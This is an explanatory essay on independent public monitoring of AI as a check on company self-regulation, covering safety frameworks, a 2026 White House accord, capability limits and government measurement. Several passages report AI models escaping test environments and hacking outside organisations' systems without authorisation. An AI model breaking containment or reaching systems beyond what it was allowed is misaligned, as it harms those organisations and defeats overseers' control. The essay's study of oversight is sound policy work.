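# Independent Public Monitoring of AI as a Check on Industry Self-Regulation

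## Public monitoring and self-regulation of AI: the background

The few companies that build the world's most capable AI models mostly write their own safety rules, test their own models and decide what to publish about the results. Independent public monitoring is a proposal for a publicly funded body to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, repeat the measurements as the systems change, and report to policymakers. Companies could still judge their own work, but the public body would also judge it, using evidence it had gathered itself.

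The proposal responds to a practical problem. Developers train AI models, and often use them internally, before releasing them to customers. The strongest models at any given time are therefore likely to be ones the public has never used, and outsiders learn what those models can do when a company chooses to reveal it.

### An unreleased model and a famous problem

On 8 September 2026, soon after releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that another model, not yet released, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This is one of seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The model proved that they can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force, can reach a point where its speed grows without limit.

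According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training the model since 28 August and considered it "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. About 10,000 AI agents, running on the model at once and exchanging messages, reached the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT‑6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. The public found out three days after the agents reached the proof and eleven days after training began.

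Eleven days is not long, and OpenAI said it thought it was important to inform the world about the pace of progress. But the company chose the date, and competition seems to have strongly influenced its choice. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI made the announcement 12 hours after Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published closely related results, which he had obtained with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival developer. Buckmaster and Alpöge had hurried their release because word of their progress had leaked to OpenAI.

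Outsiders could check the proof but little else. OpenAI wrote that the model had shown unprecedented performance on its benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), that monitoring and isolation had been in place throughout, and that nobody had looked at specific user data to solve the problem. Outsiders could not verify any of these claims, and the last one mattered to an ongoing dispute. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from work that he and Alpöge had done using OpenAI's own products. OpenAI replied that neither had seen that work before its release, but added that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's usage had helped to improve its models. Settling the matter would require records that OpenAI holds.

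Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that the company knows much more than the people who must judge or govern it. A mathematical proof is about the mildest case, because outsiders can check it themselves. If the model had instead turned out to be unusually good at breaking into computer networks, outsiders would have had no file to download and verify, and the company would have had stronger reasons to keep quiet.

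The asymmetry also worsens a problem that policymakers would face anyway. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies already hold some of the missing evidence, and public monitoring could shorten the wait only for that part, because the rest does not exist yet.

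### What outsiders get to see

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable at any given time. The models in this category change as developers build better ones. GPT-6 Astra was a frontier model on release, and within days its developer was training a better one.

The main public document about a released frontier model is usually the system card, in which the company describes the model's capabilities, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Both documents can be detailed and candid, but the company writes them and decides what to leave out.

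Anyone can also study a released model by using it. Academic researchers and journalists do this constantly, and it works well for many questions, such as whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice. But an ordinary customer cannot remove the safeguards to see what the model would do without them, inspect the training records, or question the engineers. Access beyond the customer's is called privileged access, and it ranges from an early look at a model to a desk in the developer's office. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the UK government, tells prospective recruits that its staff have "priority access to top models". Even with generous access, a tester's budget limits what they can learn. Quanta Magazine reported that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost of the September effort at several million dollars, so an outside tester with the same model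 but a small budget might never have found out what 10,000 agents could do with it.

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before the company releases it. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let US officials evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The evaluators work at CAISSI (then called CAISI), the government's centre for testing frontier models, which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. A later executive order allows the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release. Participation is voluntary for developers, as the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* noted.

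Both arrangements are timed to public releases, so they can miss what happens earlier. OpenAI's September model was doing important work within days of starting training, and it was still being trained when the company made its announcement. An evaluator who arrived a month before a product launch could have missed that whole episode. In a 2026 essay on oversight of AI developers, the policy writer Anton Leicht similarly argues that the critical moment for a government to step in might come long before deployment, when a company decides how to set up a training run. He concludes that outsiders should watch the company as a whole instead of examining one finished model after another.

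### Who sets the standard, who collects the evidence, who can act

People use "oversight" for arrangements that have little in common. They differ in who decides what is acceptable, who finds out what is happening, and who can act if it is unacceptable.

Under self-regulation, a company or industry writes and enforces its own rules, and there is no legal penalty for breaking them. Safety frameworks are a form of self-regulation. So are voluntary commitments, which are public promises that the law does not require a company to keep, even when its executives make them alongside a president.

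Public monitoring moves the second task to a publicly funded organisation, which need not set any standards. A national statistics office can report unemployment every month without ruling on how much is tolerable, and an AI monitor could likewise report how well models write malicious software or how many firms have replaced staff with them. Some versions of the proposal add legal powers, such as a right to demand documents, but its core is measurement and reporting.

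In private auditing, a third-party auditor, which is a private organisation separate from the developer, examines the developer's models or practices against a standard. This requires a source for the standard and funding for the auditor.

Regulation is legally binding oversight, in which a legislature or agency sets the standard and can punish a company that falls short of it.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who collects the evidence | Who can act on it |
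|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company or its industry | The company | The company |
| Public monitoring | Possibly nobody; the monitor chooses what to measure | A publicly funded body | Policymakers, if they decide to; the company, if it wishes |
| Private auditing | The industry, a standards body or a government | A private auditor | Whoever receives the audit, often the company itself |
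| Regulation | A legislature or agency | An agency, or companies and auditors with a legal duty to report | An agency or court, with penalties |

Real arrangements do not fit neatly into the table, and the three questions are most useful for analysing them. In Britain, a public body collects evidence but is not a regulator. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK policy on AI, describes how the government set up an institute to monitor risks but, unlike the EU, did not regulate the development of frontier models. A government elected in 2024 promised to introduce such regulation but had not done so when the history was written.

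In early August 2026, the White House met the leading developers and agreed on a new voluntary framework for frontier models. The government has kept its contents private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The parties to the framework know what standard it sets, but citizens and smaller competitors cannot tell whether anyone meets it.

A company that hires an external auditor may still hold much of the power over its own oversight. The six companies that signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, while a committee of each company's own board is to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditor will gather some of the evidence, but the company chooses the auditor and its own directors read the findings.

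Leicht proposes a different division of roles, in which evaluators from private organisations would work permanently inside AI developers on the government's authority but have almost no power of their own. They would observe, investigate and report, and any further action would require a separate government decision. He points out that developers currently admit outside evaluators only voluntarily.

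These examples suggest that a person can sensibly want to change one answer without changing the others. Someone can want a public body to collect evidence without supporting fines, and anyone who supports fines still has to explain where the regulator will get its evidence.

### A short chronology

Governments have acted in all three areas since 2021, mostly by agreement with the companies. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the US vice president was still praising cooperation over regulation that September.

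- August 2021: Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, propose that governments build the capacity to measure and track AI for themselves.
- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make a set of voluntary commitments at the White House, which *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* summarised at the time.
- November 2023: Britain founds the AI Safety Institute, later the AI Security Institute, and hosts the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.
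- May 2024: Around a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies from several continents promise to publish how they will measure the risks of their frontier models, as ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reported.
- August and September 2025: The first legal duties for developers of general-purpose models take effect under the EU's AI Act, and California enacts a transparency law for frontier developers.
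- 29 September 2026: President Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the next day.

### Four positions and the questions that divide them

There are four positions on what should come next. The first is that companies should go on regulating themselves, since they understand their systems best and can change a rule in a week. The second is that a public body should track AI and inform policymakers. The third is that private auditors should do this work, since they may be able to hire faster than a government and keep officials at a distance from private firms. The fourth is that only the law will bind a company under pressure. Many people hold two of these positions at once, but the positions rest on different guesses about five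 questions of fact.

- Do companies keep their promises? Self-regulation depends on this, especially where a promise delays a release or costs money. If companies mostly do keep them, an outside body has less to add.
- What do other industries show? Other sectors have lived with self-regulation, auditors and public inspectors for far longer than AI has, although few of them had products that changed this fast.
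- Can public bodies see and measure enough? A monitor with a customer's access would have learned of OpenAI's September model on the same morning as everyone else.
- Do they stay independent? Regulatory capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Leicht concedes that the familiarity which makes evaluators useful inside a company also makes them less likely to confront it, and he describes the American testing centre as caught up in the politics of its own department.
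- Do their findings change anything? A monitor without powers needs somebody else to act on what it reports. Advocates of binding law doubt that anybody reliably will, and if they are right, better measurement would leave governments well informed and companies free to carry on as before.

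## The case for companies regulating themselves

The US government will stick to a self-regulatory framework for major AI developers, Duball reported on 30 September 2026 in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The day before, President Trump met the heads of six AI companies and praised what he called "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

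The executives talked more about trust. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "safety is how trust is earned". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, also defended the competitive market that self-regulation leaves in place. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power".

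### Why a company might regulate itself well

The people who train a model know what went into it and how it behaved during training, and some of the most useful measurements exist only in their records. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores on a technical measure of progress for models going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents working on its systems, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders with only a customer account could not have measured any of this.

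That is a good reason to get evidence from companies, but it does not settle who should judge it. Knowledge inside a company also has to reach someone willing to act on it. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the White House meeting that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Self-regulation can also move faster than legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Pachocki proposed his measure as a shared safety standard on 22 November 2026, and by 4 December a rival company had published its own figures and a critique. But companies can loosen their rules just as quickly, and some have already weakened their promises to pause.

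Companies can also try different methods at the same time, which is valuable while nobody knows which will work. OpenAI favours limits tied to a measure of general capability. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams, verify its safety practices and report incidents. Lawmakers might have to choose one method early, and could choose badly. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But developers keep getting more out of the same computing power, so a model under that line today may be stronger than one that was over it two years ago. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a personal comment making a similar point from a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

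A law can leave such details to an agency, so this counts against detailed statutes more than against binding law in general. A weakness of voluntary experiments is that nobody has to adopt the method that turns out best.

The last argument is that safety is in companies' own interest. After a serious accident, customers and researchers can move to a rival, and politicians may impose the rules that companies had hoped to avoid. Investors may also care about safety. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. Nuclear operators in the United States set up a self-regulator after the Three Mile Island accident because an accident at one plant threatened them all.

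I think this argument is sound for accidents that customers can see and trace to one company, but much weaker for the largest accidents. A company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, so no fall in its share price would be in proportion to the harm from a catastrophe, most of which other people would bear. In a leaked prospectus for its listing, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

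### How a safety framework works

A safety framework turns self-regulation into a procedure. The company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and tests each new model against that threshold. If a model crosses the threshold, the company applies a safeguard it described in advance, or holds the model back until the safeguard is ready. Deciding this beforehand spares managers from having to invent a policy during a product launch.

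Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treats help with chemical and biological weapons as a dangerous capability and sets two thresholds for it. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known kinds of weapons. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons. To find out whether a model has reached either threshold, testers give it problems that a weapon-maker would face, ask experts to probe it for dangerous advice, and compare how far people get with and without its help.

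Such tests often give no clear answer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It added classifiers, AI systems that screen conversations and block help with these weapons. It also tightened security around the model's weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to run the model without the classifiers. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again treated the model as reaching the lower threshold. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one.

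The procedure limits the burden on a company, which adds a safeguard only when a model may be dangerous enough to need it. But Anthropic chose the capability, set the thresholds, ran the tests and decided how to treat an unclear result. In 2025 it chose caution. A company under more pressure could follow the same steps and make the opposite choice, and an outsider reading the system card would struggle to tell whether that was reasonable. Outside groups do now score companies on how well they follow their own frameworks.

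### The White House accord

Each framework covers one company, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 gives six companies a common structure. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here means AI, although researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

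The text fills one page and sets out "four layers of controls and auditing". In Mascellino's account, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

- internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal;
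- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee this work, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Monitoring during training is better than checks timed to a product launch. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into technical systems or access them in unintended ways. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. Supporters of self-regulation can fairly point to how quickly the companies responded, although they had failed to prevent the incidents.

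The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories committed to its measures while accepting that it may eventually make sense to turn them into law. They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive step, but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

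On 3 December the White House announced that the companies have agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. This gap need not matter if the auditors start work after the standards are set, but until the standards exist, it is hard to say what passing an audit would mean.

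### A shared limit on capability

None of the four layers sets a limit on how capable a model may become before its safeguards have to improve. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

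The idea resembles a safety framework, except that all developers would share the same threshold, and it would concern general capability instead of a particular danger. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A perplexity of ten means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

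Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that predicting text is close to the source of a model's intelligence. Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and in his view most of their other techniques harness the intelligence that this stage produces. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is also practical for oversight because a developer can measure it long before there is a product for outsiders to test. Altman suggested that discussing perplexity could help the companies develop the standards they had promised under the accord.

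Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He shared the underlying worry, which he described as recursive self-improvement without human oversight, meaning that AI systems build ever more capable successors while people lose track. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants, and loss does not measure what they learn there.

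OpenAI's data support the first of these objections. Mowshowitz observed that pretraining scores differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later training and from the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress. He added that scores depend on the training data and on the tokeniser, the scheme that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts, so two companies' scores may not be comparable. He still considered the measure highly useful, especially for following one company's models over time.

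This exchange is probably the best recent evidence for self-regulation. Two rivals volunteered commercially sensitive data, and specialists found the main flaws in the proposal within days. However, the exchange has not yet produced a rule. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not specify what the first limit should be, who would check that developers complied, or what would happen to a developer that did not.

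### Competition and antitrust law

A company that holds back may lose to one that does not. Suppose two developers would both prefer that both slow down. Continuing at full speed still looks better to each developer, because it can win customers and investment if the other slows down and avoid being left behind if the other continues. This holds unless each can see what the other is doing and would lose something by breaking an agreement to slow down.

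The companies describe their situation in much the same terms. OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of an isolated test environment in September. It later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reported. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. Anthropic wrote that it would expect its measurements to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of progress, which suggests that its current choices depend partly on its rivals. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

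An agreement would be the natural solution, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A pact to limit how capable AI models become could look like a pact to sell customers a worse product. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on roughly this theory, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the experts questioned opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

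The accord is probably safer in this respect than a capability limit. Companies in many industries agree on common ways to check their products, whereas a ceiling on capability restricts the product itself. Pachocki's version may reduce the risk. As Kaplan described it, developers would adopt the common limits individually, and US courts distinguish between rivals who make an agreement and rivals who independently do the same thing. But each developer could also abandon a limit without the others' consent, and its competitors would have to plan for that.

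## The case for a public body that tracks AI and informs policymakers

A shared limit on AI capability would need someone to check it, and a government could do so only if it employed people who know how to measure AI. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should build that capacity, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Jess Whittlestone was then a researcher at Cambridge University and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the proposal came partly from inside the industry that governments would monitor.

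Whittlestone and Clark began by pointing out that facial recognition, faked videos and biased software had all spread before governments knew how to respond. Officials mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and haphazard. Yet researchers had been working on the underlying technologies for over a decade, publishing papers and test scores throughout. Governments were not collecting this information systematically, although they compile inflation figures every month.

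### Measurement, monitoring and what to monitor

Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. Monitoring means repeating a measurement over time so that policymakers can see changes and act on them. A single test might show that a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with one regional accent than with another, but it would take repeated tests to show whether the developer's updates are closing the gap. Repetition matters more for AI than for most products because developers keep changing systems after selling them, so a system that met a standard in January may fail it in June.

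Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor two things, one of which was the behaviour of systems already on the market. Officials would buy or subscribe to commercial products and test them on prepared datasets for bias, unreliability and potential for misuse. Academics and NIST had already done this for face recognition, but only occasionally, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous results. Governments would pay for new tests where no good ones existed.

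The other was the development of new capabilities. Much of this tracking would be desk work, such as counting papers in each field, following scores on standard tests, and estimating how much data and computing power developers use. Comparing several measures can reveal more than any one alone. Researchers had long tested image recognition on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and had later built harder variants from confusing photographs and from cartoons and sculptures. If scores rise quickly on the original set but slowly on the variants, systems' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, which a regulator might want to know before hospitals start buying them.

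An Amazon robotics contest shows why it matters who runs a test. Every year from 2015 to 2017, robots in the contest picked items and stowed them on shelves, which gave the public useful information about how well robots could do warehouse work. Amazon then dropped the contest, apparently because it was disappointed by the progress, but a labour ministry would have learned as much from slow progress as from fast progress.

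### Uses, pilot projects and the choice of government

Whittlestone and Clark proposed six uses for the results:

- checking whether products comply with regulation, and go on complying after updates;
- publishing rankings, for instance of the fairest systems, so that buyers can compare products and companies have a reason to improve them;
- setting common methods for assessing a system's impact, so that industry does not write the tests it must pass;
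- comparing one country's strengths in AI with another's;
- directing research money;
- giving early warning of risks and opportunities.

They suggested using the data to guide research funding. A field that makes rapid progress with few researchers may be a good investment, while one that produces many papers but little progress is probably stuck and may need more targeted help.

Whittlestone and Clark listed eight pilot projects, most of them modest. Governments could examine whom AI datasets represent and pay to fill the gaps, use publication data to judge national competitiveness, run contests to find flaws in vision systems, or fund better tests in commercially important fields. They could also track which job tasks AI performs, which harms it causes, which sectors adopt it, and who controls the talent, data and computing power. Whittlestone and Clark wanted to start small because they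 saw a risk that a government would set up a "measurement body" with no connection to the officials who make decisions, producing figures that nobody had asked for. Each pilot should therefore begin with a policy problem and a named department that needs an answer.

They gave three reasons for doing the core work inside government. Analysts who work near policymakers are more likely to measure what those policymakers need. The public sector would gain technical staff who could advise on other matters too. And a government that owns its datasets and tools can use them to study a new question without depending on a contractor. Universities and companies could still do much of the work, provided the government set the objectives.

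In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments would analyse what was commercially available and would not seek more than "the information a standard customer could expect to get", though companies might share some confidential information about security threats. This limit suited developers, as did the suggestion that better information would let governments intervene in less restrictive ways than regulation. Clark's position in the industry is a reason to notice this, but a company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny is unlikely to have helped propose more of it.

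Ordinary access was also more useful in 2021, when developers published more about how they built their models. *Keeping an eye on AI* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023), a study of how the British government could do such monitoring, noted that OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. By October 2026, the AI Security Institute was warning in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Customers cannot observe that stage, so the footnote is the most dated part of the proposal.

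### One monitoring cycle, from measure to decision

Whittlestone and Clark suggested that a spike in research on AI for cyberattacks might prompt a government to spend more on cyberdefence. An example with invented figures shows what would have to happen between the spike and the spending.

Suppose a security ministry wants to know whether AI is helping attackers more than defenders. The monitor writes 200 tasks in which a model must break into a test system and 200 in which it must find and fix a weakness. Every quarter, it gives the best available models the same tools, time and budget, and records the best score on each set.

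| Quarter | Attack tasks completed | Repair tasks completed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 18% | 2 |
| Second | 29% | 22% | 7 |
| Third | 41% | 26% | 15 |
| Fourth | 55% | 31% | 24 |

With 200 tasks of each kind, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about ten points, so the results from the first two quarters are inconclusive. The ministry and the monitor agreed in advance to hold a review if the gap exceeded 12 points in two successive quarters, and the fourth quarter's result triggers one. The monitor then checks for mundane explanations. Models may have seen some of the attack tasks during training, for example, so it writes new ones and repeats the test. If the gap persists, the ministry pays for faster software repairs in hospitals and local councils. The monitor continues testing and also starts counting how many of those organisations still run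 vulnerable software, to find out whether the money helped.

Test scores are a rough guide to danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a model that scores 90% on a programming test may still be unable to build working software. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, adds that scores are hard to turn into levels of risk, which makes it hard to set clear red lines. The imaginary ministry can still act on the scores, since better-defended hospitals are worth having even if the trend turns out to be an artefact. The same scores would be a much weaker basis for banning a model.

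The United States has a process that connects a measurement to an action, as Whittlestone and Clark wanted. The June 2026 executive order on vetting models before release directs national security agencies to build a classified test of cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a model that reaches the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks a participating developer for early access to it. However, the process judges one model at a time, and the public cannot see the threshold.

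### Three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark ended with three predictions of what would happen if governments did not adopt their proposal. Each is specific enough to test, at least roughly.

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy AI that harms others, and governments will lack the tools to respond | Harms that a routine test would have revealed early, in areas where no agency was testing | Equally frequent harms where agencies did test, or prompt action by courts and existing regulators |
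| Information asymmetries will widen, and surprised policymakers will make hurried, ill-informed laws | Companies disclosing less over time; laws that follow a surprising release and soon need rewriting | Companies disclosing more over time; equally hurried laws where officials were well informed |
| Private money will fill the gap with measurement that serves commercial interests | Developers funding most of the testing, and testers neglecting harms to people who are not customers | Plentiful independent funding, or developer-funded testers who publish findings that hurt their funders |

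The effect of public monitoring is harder to test because some governments have already begun it. Britain founded its AI safety institute in 2023 and the United States followed, so the clearest comparisons are between the years before and after, or between risks that public bodies track and risks they ignore.

The prediction about harmful deployments is the hardest to judge. A harmful product alone would not confirm it, because companies also sell harmful products in industries that governments monitor closely. Confirming it would require showing that a measurement feasible at the time would have revealed the problem, and that an official could then have acted. The word "exploit" makes the prediction even harder to confirm, because it suggests that companies knew nobody was looking and took advantage.

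Early evidence on information asymmetry mostly supported the prediction. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Mulani and Whittlestone, 2023) described policymaking after ChatGPT's launch as "hasty and panicked" and observed that developers were disclosing less about their models. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act had not dealt with foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which products like ChatGPT run. Lawmakers had to add them later. But the Act does not seem hurried, since its duties for such models took effect more than four years after the Commission proposed it. And in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements they had previously kept private. Outsiders therefore know more about some things than they did, but the companies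 are also doing more that outsiders could miss.

In 2023, Whittlestone and Clark's prediction about commercial measurement looked too pessimistic. The Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed seven efforts to track AI and found that venture capitalists, a university, non-profits, a forecasting company and the European Commission were behind them, but no AI developer was. Since then, the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire their own auditors, which is closer to what the two feared. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) restates their worry and treats tests of frontier models as a public good, meaning that they benefit everyone and private buyers will therefore underfund them. It proposes publicly funded institutes, legally insulated from the companies they evaluate, with enough money to hire leading professionals as evaluators.

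### The checks-and-balances argument

A more general argument for outside scrutiny does not depend on any prediction. It has four steps:

1. The developer builds the system, chooses the test and profits from a pass.
2. Nobody should be the sole judge in their own case.
3. Someone with different interests must therefore be able to look.
4. That party has interests too, and needs checks of its own.

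James Madison set out the political version while defending the proposed US Constitution. In *The Federalist* no. 10 (1787), he wrote that "No man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause", because interest would bias his judgement and perhaps corrupt his integrity. *The Federalist* no. 51 (February 1788) described a remedy that did not require better people. Madison argued that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", so each branch of government should have the means and the motive to resist the others. He saw the same policy in private as well as public affairs. He also wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself.

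Madison added that the members of each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing those of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. A monitor would not meet these conditions if AI companies chose its staff or funded it.

The case for a public body holds even if companies report honestly. A company can truthfully report that its model passed an easy test, and even a scrupulous company has trouble proving that it is scrupulous. A conflict of interest does not prove that anyone has reported falsely, and companies sometimes publish things that embarrass them, as Anthropic did when it disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

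To illustrate the second problem, suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that a developer's test catches 80% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. If the developer always reports honestly, a reported pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If the developer hides half of its failures, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%. Outsiders who cannot tell whether a developer is honest must assume something in between, so an honest developer gets less credit than it deserves. A monitor that could repeat the test would help that developer as well as the public.

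Madison's reasoning also suggests that rival companies could check each other's ambitions without a public body. Anthropic's Kaplan found weaknesses in OpenAI's proposed measure of capability within days. However, a rival cannot inspect OpenAI's records, and no company should want it to. Rivals also share some interests, such as avoiding rules that would be expensive for all of them.

A more serious difficulty is that a monitor of the kind Whittlestone and Clark proposed can only inform others of a danger, whereas Madison's branches could block one another. Britain's institute, for example, depends on the goodwill of developers, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, and has itself said that it is not trying to impose requirements on them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November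 2026 that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor any action when public and company assessments differ. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), states that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. The checks-and-balances argument therefore establishes that someone other than the developers should be able to examine AI systems, but not what should happen if they find a problem.

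The monitor also needs independent checks. Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objected that no outsider can catch errors, and recommended that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, assess the models first. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

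### What only a government can collect

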